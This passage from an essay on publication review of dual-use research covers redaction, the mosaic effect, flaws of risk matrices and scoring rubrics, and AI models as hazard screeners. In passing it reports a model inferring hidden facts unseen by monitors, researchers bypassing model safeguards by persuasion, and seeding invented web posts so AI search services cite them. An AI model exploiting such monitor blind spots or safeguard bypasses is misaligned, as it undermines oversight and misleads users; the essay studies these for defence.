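Withholding only the code now protects much less than it did in 2019. In the invented example, each of the 20 groups accounts for 10 of the 200 expected casualties. If only eight groups could write the code themselves, withholding it would reduce expected casualties from 200 to 80. If agents enabled another 10 groups to write it, withholding it would reduce expected casualties only to 180.

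Agents also help honest researchers rebuild the code, so withholding it hinders them less. But a rebuilt program won't contain the original's mistakes. If the published result came from a programming error, other researchers may fail to reproduce it without learning why.

Some AI companies' models may refuse to build an obviously harmful tool, but this offers little protection when the request looks harmless, such as a request to implement a general training method.

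### Where the line still works

How well the line separates safe from unsafe release depends on what a misuser still has to do after reading the idea:

| Kind of AI paper | What still stands in the way | Does the line work? | What to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing molecules or proteins | Laboratory work | Usually | Dangerous designs, and sometimes the data |
| A model that takes a huge training run | Computing power and data | Yes, until costs fall | The trained weights |
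| Flaws found by a long search | Repeating the search | For a limited time | The specific flaws, until a fix is in place |
| A software method explained in full | A few days' work by an AI agent | Barely | The method as well as the code |
| A simple trick, such as a way of wording a request | Almost nothing | No | The idea itself, if anything |

For papers in the bottom two rows, withholding the code mostly gives a false sense of security. Reviewers have to decide whether the method or idea itself is safe to release. If it is, they should normally publish the code too, so that others can check the work.

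Before relying on a redaction, reviewers can ask trusted programmers or an AI agent to try to build a harmless version of the method from the redacted draft. If the agent fails, the reviewers have evidence only about that agent. The published text will still be available when better agents arrive, so for most software papers redaction delays reconstruction by an unknown amount of time.

Redaction makes a paper's results harder to verify, but reviewers can reduce this problem by having outsiders check the full work in private. In the H5N1 case, unpublished data and clarifications from the meeting at the World Health Organization helped change the majority's view of the danger. A redacted AI paper could likewise name an independent team that had seen everything and report which results the team reproduced.

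## Harmless papers that are dangerous together

The mosaic effect is the hazard that arises when people combine individually harmless pieces of information. Reviewers may approve two papers that each look harmless without noticing what someone could do with both. Redacting a paper also achieves little if readers can find the missing part in another one.

The effect can be large because the papers' contributions can multiply. In the simple model of an attack with five steps, an actor with a 0.3 chance at each step has about a 0.0024 chance of completing them all. Suppose five papers each raise a different step to 0.6. Each paper alone adds about 0.0024 to the chance of completing the attack, so a reviewer who judged them separately would expect all five to add about 0.012. Together they add about 0.075, roughly six times as much.

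### Secrecy law

The idea that harmless pieces can be dangerous together comes from intelligence work. *Classification of Compilations of Information*, a chapter on US secrecy rules, quotes a 1978 appeals court that compared foreign intelligence gathering to "the construction of a mosaic" from thousands of harmless-looking pieces. The Defense Department has sometimes classified lists of its research projects, even though each title was unclassified, because the full lists revealed trends in military research.

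US agencies may classify a compilation of unclassified items only under certain conditions. The rule NASA follows, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires that the compilation reveal "an additional association or relationship" that is sensitive enough to classify and that the separate items do not reveal.

People can try to get around such a rule by collecting the pieces one at a time. In a case that ended in 1982, a reporter asked the Army for ratings of all 168 major combat units. Under an Army regulation, the ratings for a single unit were unclassified. A district court ordered the Army to release all the ratings, noting that different people could each have asked for one unit's ratings, but an appeals court reversed the decision. A research group could likewise divide a hazardous project among several papers, perhaps without meaning to avoid review.

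David Pozen wrote the first detailed study of the theory, *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act* (2005). After the September 11 attacks, federal agencies used the theory more aggressively to refuse public records requests. Pozen called it "essentially valid" but thought agencies applied it too broadly and made claims under it that nobody could disprove.

### The hydrogen bomb article

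In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said that all his information came from unclassified sources. The government asked a federal court to stop publication, arguing that it could censor even public information once someone had "drawn together, synthesized and collated" it into something dangerous enough. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the judge blocked the article.

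The ruling supports the mosaic argument less than one might expect, because the judge found concepts in the article that did not appear in public sources. The judge also credited Morland's skill, since someone had to recognize the relevant information and ask the right questions or guess well. The judge thought the article probably wasn't a do-it-yourself guide but might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get a bomb sooner. This concern is about marginal uplift for an actor that already has factories and scientists.

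Experts disagreed about the danger. The physicist Hans Bethe swore that the public literature did not contain the design concepts in the article. Morland writes in *The 1979 Bethe-Kidder Correspondence* that Ray Kidder, who designed nuclear weapons at the Livermore laboratory, became the star witness in favor of publication.

The government dropped its case in September, a day after a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter on the subject, and The Progressive ran the article in November. Babcock and O'Toole (1979), in *H-Bomb Scientists Suspected of Leaks*, reported that energy officials suspected scientists at government laboratories of helping the writers. If the officials were right, the case is not a pure example of the mosaic effect, because it shows what a journalist can do with public sources and some expert hints.

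### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

A cleaner example comes from medicine. In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold narrows the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes too much. By 1986 scientists had published about 2,000 articles on the syndrome and about 1,000 on fish oil in the diet, but the two groups of researchers seemed unaware of each other. Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, noticed that both sets of articles discussed how thick blood is, how readily platelets clump and how blood vessels react. He was the first to propose that fish oil might help Raynaud's patients by improving whichever of these were abnormal in them.

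Researchers at Albany Medical College then tested fish oil on Raynaud's patients in a controlled trial with 32 participants. They concluded that fish oil may help patients tolerate cold and delay the spasms. Swanson took this as support for the broader claim that separate literatures can contain undiscovered knowledge. A trial this small is weak evidence for a treatment, but it shows that the idea was worth testing.

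Researchers now call the method literature-based discovery. A dangerous version of it would be very hard for reviewers to catch, because no single fish oil paper contained the idea and neither did any single paper on Raynaud's. A reviewer who reads 1,000 papers one at a time makes 1,000 judgments, but the papers form far more pairs:

1,000 × 999 ÷ 2 = 499,500

Checking every pair in a set of 1,000 papers would take about four years of full-time work at one minute per pair. The same set contains about 166 million groups of three.

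Software could check the pairs faster, but nearly all of them are harmless, so most of its warnings would be false. Suppose five of the 499,500 pairs are dangerous, and a program correctly clears 99 percent of the rest. It would still flag nearly 5,000 harmless pairs, and somebody would have to look through them to find the five dangerous ones.

### What AI changes

Swanson had to read two literatures, whereas a language model has often trained on large parts of both. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether models can infer a fact that no single training document states. The worry was that developers might remove a dangerous fact from a model's training data but leave hints in other documents.

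In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-3.5 further on statements giving the distance and direction from "City 50337" to known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometers away. No statement gave the city's real name. Afterward, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food. It did this without writing out any reasoning, so a person monitoring its output would not have seen it work out the answer.

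GPT-3.5 showed this ability on all five kinds of task in the study, but unreliably, and it failed to learn some of the mathematical functions it was given. The study also provided about 5,000 training examples for each hidden city, while the scientific literature might contain only a handful of hints about a dangerous fact. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four kinds of task that both models tried, and both are now very old. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) covers models' related ability to use facts from earlier training to interpret new examples.

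Anyone can give a model a stack of papers and ask what follows from them, so misuse doesn't depend on the model making such connections silently. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) cites preliminary evidence from 2023 that language models can synthesize scientific findings in fields such as biochemistry, and predicts that the information hazard will grow as models improve. In *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* (2026), models turned well-meant research into harmful proposals that looked technically plausible, but only after the researchers had used persuasion to bypass the models' safeguards. Nobody carried out the proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would work.

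Reviewers can also use a model to look for dangerous combinations. On a system that outsiders can't see, they could give it the draft and the 50 most closely related papers, and ask what a reader could do with all of them that no single paper makes possible. The answers would include many false alarms, but searching 50 papers is much easier than checking all 499,500 pairs in a set of 1,000.

### A search through 52,713 biology preprints

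In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried large-scale screening of preprints, papers posted before peer review, from the biology server bioRxiv. They searched titles and abstracts for keywords such as the names of dangerous pathogens, then had GPT-4.1 score the newest 1,000 matches three times each, from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. They flagged a preprint if it averaged at least 3 on any criterion.

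| Group | Preprints |
|---|---|
| Collected, from 2024 and 2025 | 52,713 |
| Matched a keyword | 2,361 |
| Scored by GPT-4.1 | 1,000 |
| Flagged on at least one criterion | 232 |
| Flagged for dual use research of concern | 114 |
| Flagged for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential | 142 |
| Flagged for practical details, such as production methods | 53 |
| Flagged in all three categories | 13 |

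The 232 flagged preprints are 23 percent of those the model scored, but the keyword search had already picked out the most likely candidates. If the search's other matches were similar, about 1 percent of the whole collection would be flagged. Even that may overstate the amount of worrying research, because any work on a pathogen that could plausibly cause a pandemic meets one of the criteria, whether or not anyone has made the pathogen more dangerous.

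The scores also depend heavily on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the screened preprints an average of 1.16 across all criteria, while gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19. GPT-4.1's scores also varied between runs. Agreement ranged from 0.33 to 0.80, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement, and only eight of the 17 criteria reached the usual minimum for tentative conclusions. Two of the least consistent criteria were details of weaponization and ways to make or acquire an agent, which a reviewer would particularly want to score correctly.

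Sharma and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They read no full texts, did no large-scale check with human experts, and used only English-language preprints and keywords from US and Australia Group lists. They say the scores measure what information is available, not what anyone could do with it, and they do not claim the flagged preprints are dangerous.

For the mosaic effect, the main limitation is that the model scored each preprint separately. The study counts combinations of warning signs only within the same abstract. Two preprints that each scored 2 would pass, even if one supplied what the other lacked.

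The team also suggests using its method to choose which papers to leave out of a model's training data. *Connecting the Dots* is a reason to doubt that this would be enough, since the remaining papers may still contain the hints.

### Small steps that add up

Papers can also become dangerous together without anyone combining them cleverly. A reviewer normally compares a paper with what is already public, so each approved paper becomes part of the baseline for the next.

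Suppose each of the 20 groups in the invented example starts with a 0.1 percent chance of a successful attack each year. At 5,000 casualties per attack, that is 100 expected casualties a year. Reviewers approve any paper that raises the chance by no more than a tenth of its current value, and each paper in a series raises it by exactly a tenth.

| Papers published | Yearly chance for each group | Expected casualties a year | Added by the latest paper |
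|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 100 | |
| 1 | 0.11% | 110 | 10 |
| 8 | 0.21% | 214 | 19 |
| 16 | 0.46% | 459 | 42 |
| 25 | 1.08% | 1,083 | 98 |

All 25 papers pass, and the expected harm rises almost elevenfold. Each paper adds more expected harm than the one before, because it adds a tenth of a larger total. If the reviewers had compared every paper with the original baseline and refused to let the chance more than double, they would have rejected the eighth.

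AI companies have the same problem with their models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers do not consistently say whether they compare a new model with the world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* warns that standards could collapse suddenly if one company relaxes its safeguards and many others follow.

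*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope" to judge an open-weights release by comparing it with the developer's previous one, as OpenAI did with the last version of GPT-2. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists shifting baselines as a difficulty because overall risk could rise undetected. The problem is probably worse for papers, because thousands of laboratories publish them, whereas only a few companies make the leading models, and nobody tracks the papers' combined risk.

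A fixed baseline also has a problem, because it counts harm from the first seven papers against the eighth. Withholding the eighth paper would prevent only 19 casualties a year and leave the other 195, so its authors could fairly object. It seems best to calculate both figures. The current baseline shows how much harm withholding this paper would prevent, and the fixed one shows when a whole line of research needs a different policy, such as more work on countermeasures.

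Any limit on the total will be somewhat arbitrary. The chapter on compilations mentions a puzzle in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but the locations of all 500 are secret. It is unclear whether an official should classify a list of 23, or of 499.

### An argument that could block anything

Almost any fact could be useful to someone who already had the right other facts. Pozen told WNYC Studios that the mosaic argument could therefore extend to "pretty much anything", and that it is nearly impossible to rebut a claim about unknown adversaries who might use information in unknown ways. According to *The Mosaic Theory* (Jaffer, 2010), hardly anyone disputes that insignificant information can become significant in combination, but people do dispute whether this justifies keeping a particular piece secret.

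Courts have disagreed about how far to trust the mosaic argument. In September 2001 the chief US immigration judge closed a class of deportation hearings to the public. One appeals court accepted the closure, relying heavily on an FBI expert's mosaic argument, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. Another ruled against the blanket closure in *Detroit Free Press, et al. v. Ashcroft, et al* (2002). Pozen objected that the first court had approved closing every such hearing without looking at the issues in each one. A reviewer who withheld every paper on a subject because some of them might be dangerous together would make the same mistake.

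One defense is to require reviewers to write down what readers can already do, what missing piece the paper adds, and what the combination would make possible. A reviewer who can't fill in the last part has only a general worry. The chapter on compilations supports this requirement with its keystone principle, which holds that if a whole picture is secret, at least one of its pieces must be secret too. When every piece is already public, a list of them reveals nothing that an adversary couldn't assemble.

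The chapter's claim that any number of harmless items must add up to zero damage is too strong, though. The five papers that together add six times the sum of their separate effects are a counterexample. By the chapter's reasoning, someone should have classified one of the five, but that doesn't help a reviewer who notices the danger after four have come out. The fifth may then be the only one left to protect, even if it is the least alarming.

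Reviewers should also name who could combine the parts. Officials following the chapter are to assume a reader who is highly qualified and knows all the related public information. This assumption fits a foreign intelligence service better than a gang of fraudsters, and applying it to every paper would lead to far too many restrictions. A reviewer can test it by giving a current AI model the public papers, first without the draft and then with it. If the model finds the dangerous combination without the draft, withholding the draft protects very little. If it finds the combination only with the draft, then the draft supplies the missing piece, and the model is a tool that could combine it with the public papers.

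Reviewers can examine related papers as a group. Dividing 1,000 papers into 50 groups of 20 reduces the number of pairs to compare from 499,500 to 9,500, or about 2 percent. But sorting by subject would have put papers on fish oil and papers on Raynaud's syndrome in different groups. It would be better to sort papers by the harm they might contribute to and the step they make easier, so that a biology paper and a software paper that help with the same attack go to the same reviewer.

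## Scoring rubrics versus expert judgement

A reviewer who has estimated every factor still has to combine the estimates into a decision. There are three common ways to do it:

- In a matrix, reviewers rate how likely a misuse is and how bad it would be, then look up the result in a grid. The Meselson Center's four risk groups work like this.
- With a score, they rate each factor on a short scale and add or multiply the ratings. A high total calls for a restriction.
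- With an overall judgment, experts read everything, discuss it and decide, as the NSABB did when it split 12 to 6 over one of the H5N1 papers.

### When a matrix reverses two risks

Suppose a conference sorts papers with this matrix:

| Chance of misuse | Under 100 casualties | 100 to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | Medium | High | Very high |
| Under 1% | Low | Medium | High |

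One paper carries a 0.9 percent chance of an attack with 900 casualties, and another carries a 1.1 percent chance of an attack with 110 casualties. The matrix rates the first paper medium and the second high. But the first has 8.1 expected casualties (0.009 × 900) and the second has 1.2 (0.011 × 110), so the paper with the lower rating is nearly seven times as dangerous.

A better-designed risk matrix would not remove the problem. Cox's mathematical analysis in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) found that matrices can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which a matrix from a US military standard ranks two fuel-leak hazards in the wrong order.

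These errors are most common when the likelier harms are also the milder ones. Suppose half the papers in a batch resemble the first paper and half resemble the second. For every pair with one paper from each half, the matrix rates the less dangerous paper as more dangerous, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases. Dangerous research probably often fits this pattern, because large attacks are usually rarer than small ones.

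Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps under 10 percent. Very different risks can get the same rating. In the conference's matrix, a 90 percent chance of 900 casualties is rated the same as a 1.1 percent chance of 110, though the first has about 670 times the expected harm.

A matrix is also a poor guide to which restrictions are worthwhile. If its lowest likelihood band covers everything below 1 percent, a redaction that cuts the chance of misuse from 1.1 to 0.9 percent lowers a paper's rating, although it removes less than a fifth of the expected harm. Cutting the chance from 0.9 to 0.01 percent removes almost 99 percent of the expected harm but leaves the rating unchanged.

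Cox's remaining criticism is that the ratings are subjective. If an attack might cause 50 casualties or 5,000, one reviewer may rate the most likely outcome and another the worst, and so place the same paper at opposite ends of the grid.

Narrower bands make the errors smaller. If each limit on both scales is five times the one below, two hazards in the same box can differ by a factor of at most 25, except in boxes at the ends of the scales. Such a matrix can separate a paper that poses little hazard from a very dangerous one, but it is too coarse for choosing between two papers in neighboring boxes.

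### Adding and multiplying ratings

Many scoring systems multiply the ratings, which makes sense only if a rating of 4 means twice as much as a rating of 2. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher of professional information, gives an example from British aviation guidance, whose numbers imply that a "remote" chance of a "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" chance of a "major" one. The levels only rank events, so they can't show that one risk is twice another.

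Reviewers can avoid this by making each level stand for ten times as much as the level below. They should then add the ratings instead of multiplying them:

| Chance (level) | Casualties (level) | Expected casualties | Levels added | Levels multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (3) | 1,000 (3) | 10 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.1% (2) | 10,000 (4) | 10 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.01% (1) | 100,000 (5) | 10 | 6 | 5 |

All three hazards have the same expected harm, and adding their levels correctly gives them the same score. Multiplying the levels ranks the rare catastrophe last, so a committee that multiplies will tend to neglect the hazards it should probably worry about most.

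Adding the ratings together lets a high rating on one factor make up for a zero on another. A history of pandemics, for example, would earn full marks for severity even if it gave a misuser no help. Reviewers can fix this by rating marginal uplift first and stopping if it is negligible.

People also use scales unevenly. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, reports an analysis by the risk consultant Douglas Hubbard in which 75 percent of answers on a five-point scale were 3 or 4. When scores cluster like this, a one-point change can move a paper past many others in the ranking. The post also cites research showing that people can interpret verbal descriptions very differently, even when they have guidelines on what the words mean. Defining the levels numerically should reduce that problem.

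### Formulas against experts

The best argument for scoring comes from psychology, where researchers distinguish mechanical prediction, which combines the data with an equation or a fixed rule, from clinical prediction, in which a person weighs the same data informally. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared the two on questions of human health and behavior. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis.

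Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* reviewed 136 studies and found that formulas almost always equalled or outperformed expert judgement. Formulas had no substantial advantage in more than half of the studies, so the case for them is that they seldom do worse. People seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it. A formula also gives the same answer to the same facts, which a tired committee may not.

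This evidence may not apply to hazard reviews, because the researchers in those studies could check predictions against what happened. A hospital, for example, learns which patients recovered and can adjust its formula. Hazard reviewers rarely learn whether they were right. Nobody sees what a withheld paper would have caused, and if reviewers approve a paper and no attack follows, they may have been lucky. In the invented example of 20 groups, the paper has about a 4 percent chance of leading to an attack. A committee that approved 20 such papers would have about a 44 percent chance (0.96^20) of seeing no attack from any of them.

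Without data on outcomes, nobody can work out how much weight each factor in a rubric deserves. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) point out in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* that judging the security risk of biological research requires estimating how likely bioweapons are to threaten a country and how open legitimate research is to misuse. They call such assessment "fraught with uncertainty". Reviewers also can't easily learn from one another. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that several bodies called for or adopted risk-benefit reviews after the Fink report but said little publicly about how to carry them out.

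A scoring rubric can be useful even when the right weights for its factors are unknown. The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that even formulas with equal weights often predict better than experts do. But Dawes was writing about predictions that somebody could check, and the formulas used factors whose relationship to the outcome, positive or negative, was already known.

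For hazard reviews, it seems best to have experts rate the individual factors, which people do well, and to use a fixed rule to turn the ratings into a provisional decision. The experts would rate each factor separately before discussing the paper, and they could depart from the rule if they wrote down why. Frequent departures in the record would show that either the rubric was wrong or the committee was ignoring it.

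### How far reviewers agree

A rule is only as consistent as the ratings that go into it. Researchers have seldom measured agreement between people who review dual-use research, although US policy has called for consistent oversight at every institution. *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects* argues that data on reviewers' judgments are critical to improving the process. Related fields give some idea of what to expect:

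| What the reviewers judged | How far they agreed |
|---|---|
| Grant proposals | Correlation between reviewers often 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Safety of AI responses about mental health | 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect |
| Whether a criticism of a scientific paper was correct | 86 percent of the time |
| How significant the criticism was, on three levels | 60 percent of the time |

The grant figures come from *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026), which adds that the differences are often systematic because reviewers care about different aspects of a proposal. The figures on criticisms come from *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists judged human and AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals.

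Much of the 86 percent agreement could be due to chance, because the scientists thought most of the criticisms correct. After a standard correction for chance, agreement was only 0.28, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Raw agreement can also mislead in tests of hazard reviewers, since two reviewers who each flag 5 percent of papers at random will agree on more than 90 percent of them.

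*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), the mental health study, is the closest to a hazard review because its experts were judging safety. It reports that about 27 percent of the variation in ratings reflected real differences between the AI responses, while the rest came from disagreement among the raters and measurement error. The experts disagreed most about the items with the highest stakes.

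Adding reviewers helps if their errors are independent. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of three such experts would have a reliability of about 0.52, and it would take 11 to reach 0.8. But the mental health experts disagreed because they followed different clinical approaches, and an average would hide that disagreement. If a virologist and a security official rate the same paper 1 and 5, they should explain their reasons to each other before anyone averages the scores.

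### An index of biological AI tools

In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published the Global Risk Index, which scores AI tools for biology on their potential for misuse. Reviewers of AI papers could learn from its scoring system.

To choose which tools to score in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026), the team first gathered 1,131 through a literature search, expert suggestions and a targeted search. These fell into eight categories, such as protein engineering, viral vector design and predicting the properties of pathogens. The team judged that 367 might have frontier capabilities, and picked 57 of those to cover a variety of tasks and designs.

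The index rates each of the 57 on two scales. One covers capabilities relevant to misuse, and the other covers how mature and available the tool is. A composite of the two puts the tool in one of three groups:

| Result | Number of tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action, case by case | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

The 23 percent applies to a hand-picked group of advanced tools, and most biological AI tools are probably less worrying. At least eight of the 13 red tools, more than 60 percent, were open source. Nobody can recall those, so the index came too late to affect their release.

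Because availability affects the score, a developer could use a system like this to compare ways of releasing a model. The same model should score lower behind an access check than as a free download. A reviewer who rates only a paper's topic would miss that difference.

The index's two scales don't cover the number of likely misusers, the lead time or the benefit to defenders, all of which a decision about release needs to consider. Zakaria recommends adding threat modeling and cost-benefit analysis to future assessments. The index is meant to pick out tools for closer study, and a red rating is a reason to begin that study.

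Outsiders also can't check the ratings, because the index doesn't name the 57 tools. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026), in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, took this to be a deliberate precaution and followed it in their own work. A public list of the most dangerous tools would be an information hazard, but without names, developers may never learn of ratings they would dispute.

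RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* describes the successor, which will keep the ratings up to date. A specialized language model will screen new tools by reading their technical descriptions before experts review them. Developers will also get a calculator that estimates their tool's risk from its characteristics and their release plans. RAND says the calculator will not be a safety certificate, which is wise because developers who want a low score can easily learn which answers produce one.

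### AI models as hazard reviewers

AI models could rate far more papers than any committee, but they may not agree with one another either. In January 2026, *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models* reported an experiment in which three models scored 153 research proposals. Each model rated five items about harm and seven about the feasibility of misuse from 0 to 2:

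- The harm items covered how clear the target was, how severe and how widespread the effects would be, whether the proposal got around existing protections, and how specific it was about the channel for misuse.
- The feasibility items covered whether the proposal named the materials it needed, whether people could get them, how clear the procedure was, and how much computing power, skill, time and money it took.

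Some of the levels were usefully concrete. A proposal scored 0 for time if it would take months or years, 1 if weeks, and 2 if days or less. For money, the cutoffs between levels were $50,000 and $1,000.

A third set of items covered technical soundness. The researchers put each of the three results on a scale from 1 to 5 and averaged them. GPT-4.1 gave the proposals about 4.4 on average, Grok-3 about 4.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 3.7. The models' scores were closest on harmfulness. The researchers concluded that such models can't yet serve as reliable judges and that human evaluation remains essential.

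GPT-4.1 hardly distinguished between proposals, which is a better reason to doubt its ratings than the difference between the models' averages. Among the proposals it had written itself, the lowest score and the median were both 4.33, so its ratings would be of little use for deciding which to examine first. It also recorded that one proposal named its dataset when the name was missing, while the other two models identified the omission. The averages are weaker evidence because one model can score higher than another and still rank the proposals in the same order. The study gives no coefficient showing how similar the models' rankings were, and it had no human ratings to compare them with.

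The wording of a rubric item may matter as much as the choice of model. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki* (2026), two AI judges scored 26 answers to questions about research papers. They agreed well (0.81, where 1 is perfect) on whether an answer drew on at least two papers, the one criterion they could settle by counting, and least on the most holistic criterion. Hazard reviewers could likewise replace "How feasible is misuse?" with "How many days would a competent programmer need?"

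Gemini 2.5 Pro was a judge in both studies. It was the strictest of the three judges in January, but in the later study it gave one system's answers nearly 10 out of 10, while the other judge, GPT-5.4, mostly gave them between 6 and 9. A conference would therefore have to test a model's strictness on papers like those under review, with human ratings for comparison, because a single measurement can't be used to correct the model's scores everywhere.

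All three judges in the January experiment are old models, and current ones should make fewer factual mistakes. But nobody knows how often results like these lead to attacks, so even a model that reads more accurately can't learn that from past papers.

### One paper, three methods

The October 2026 paper *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* is a good test case because its researchers explained why they published it. AI search services answer questions by citing web pages. The researchers posted invented material on sites these services often cite, and within a week eight of the 10 services cited a made-up concept. They also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented research topic. The company put up 13 posts in 28 minutes, and an hour later one service was citing one of them.

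The researchers published the measurements but not the templates for their posts, arguing among other things that defenders would gain more than manipulators. Suppose a reviewer has to decide whether that was right.

**An additive rubric.** This invented rubric gives 0 to 2 points for each of seven hazards and subtracts up to 2 for the benefit to defenders. A total of 4 or less means full publication, 5 to 9 means partial release, and 10 or more means withholding the paper. Two reasonable reviewers might score a version that includes the templates like this:

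| Factor | Lenient | Strict | What the reviewers have to go on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal uplift | 0 | 1 | Anyone can buy the service for $14, but the paper shows which sites work best |
| Lead time | 0 | 1 | The study found 13 companies that advertise related services |
| Severity | 0 | 2 | A bad choice of leggings, or false medical advice |
| Breadth | 1 | 2 | Many people use AI search |
| Irreversibility | 0 | 1 | Some services still cited posts four days after their deletion |
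| Lack of countermeasures | 1 | 2 | The paper suggests defenses that nobody has tested |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 | The paper doesn't make AI more capable |
| Benefit to defenders | −2 | −1 | Six services said the findings would be useful |
| Total | 0 | 8 | |

The lenient reviewer would publish everything, while the strict one would hold something back. Severity accounts for two of the eight points between them, and it is mostly a guess because the researchers left out medical, financial and political topics to avoid hurting anyone and did not measure whether people believed the answers. The total also does not show how the factors depend on one another. If the strict reviewer learned that the paper gave misusers no help at all, the total would drop only to 7, which would still lead to a restriction under the rubric.

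**The five-part template.** Navaie's form asks for reasons instead of points, and the reviewer has to justify withholding the templates:

| Part | Entry for the AI-search paper |
|---|---|
| Threat model | Dishonest sellers or propagandists with ordinary accounts on public websites |
| Plausibility and magnitude | Very plausible, since companies sell the service; magnitude unknown |
| Mitigation feasibility | Leaving out the templates is easy, but may not stop many people |
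| Disclosure level | Public with redactions |
| Re-evaluation | None given |

The last entry is a problem because, under Navaie's rules, a missing part is a reason to refuse the restriction. The researchers say they will not release the templates and give no date or condition for reconsidering. They could easily add one, such as the day when the main services have tested defenses in place. The form also shows a weakness in the third part. The researchers drafted their posts with ChatGPT and edited them by hand, and the paper describes the general format, so a manipulator could probably produce something similar in an afternoon.

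**The expected-harm formula.** Here the natural unit is money. The reviewer has to supply a number for every term:

| Term | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| N, misusers | 20 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Δp, extra yearly chance of success | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| H, harm from one successful campaign | $1,000 | $20,000 | $1 million |
| T, lead time | 3 months | 6 months | 2 years |
| Harm before subtracting D | $5 | $20,000 | $100 million |

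None of these numbers was measured. The closest thing to evidence for N is the marketing companies' claim to have about 2,200 clients in total, most of whom are presumably honest businesses that want attention. The study shows how well the technique works, but Δp depends on how much a reader of the paper gains over someone who hires a company.

Despite its range from $5 to $100 million, the formula becomes more helpful once the reviewer estimates D, the benefit to defenders. Suppose each of the 200 misusers in the middle case already has a 30 percent chance a year of running a successful campaign. Over six months they would do $600,000 of harm. If publication led the search services to block 5 percent of those campaigns, D would be $30,000 and publication would reduce net harm by $10,000. If they blocked only 1 percent, D would be $6,000 and publication would increase net harm by $14,000.

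The number of misusers, the harm from each campaign and the lead time affect both sides equally, so they cancel out:

Share of existing campaigns blocked at break-even = 0.01 ÷ 0.3, or about 1 in 30

This assumes that the paper helps the same people whom the defenses would stop, and that both effects last equally long. If so, whether publication helps or hurts depends on how the uplift compares with the share of campaigns that defenders would block. The cost of a misleading product recommendation affects only how much the result matters, so arguing about it would not help reviewers decide whether publication helps or hurts.

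The researchers' second reason therefore needs closer scrutiny. They had already reported their findings privately to all 10 services, so D should include only what publication adds to those warnings. Publication might add pressure on the four services that didn't acknowledge the report, and it lets other researchers test the suggested defenses. These effects could well be enough to block one campaign in 30, but nobody has shown that they are.

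Publishing the paper without the templates still seems right. Someone who can buy the result for $14 hardly needs a research paper, so the paper probably gives attackers little extra help. The public also has good reason to know how easily a stranger can get an invented claim into an AI answer. Withholding the templates probably prevents very little harm, but defenders don't need them much.

A reviewer could improve both of the guesses that matter. The reviewer could ask the search services what they have changed since the private report and what publication would lead them to change next. The reviewer could also estimate the uplift by asking a few volunteers to try to get a harmless invented claim cited, giving the paper to only half of them. A test this small couldn't distinguish an uplift of 0.01 from zero, but it could reveal one large enough to reverse the decision.
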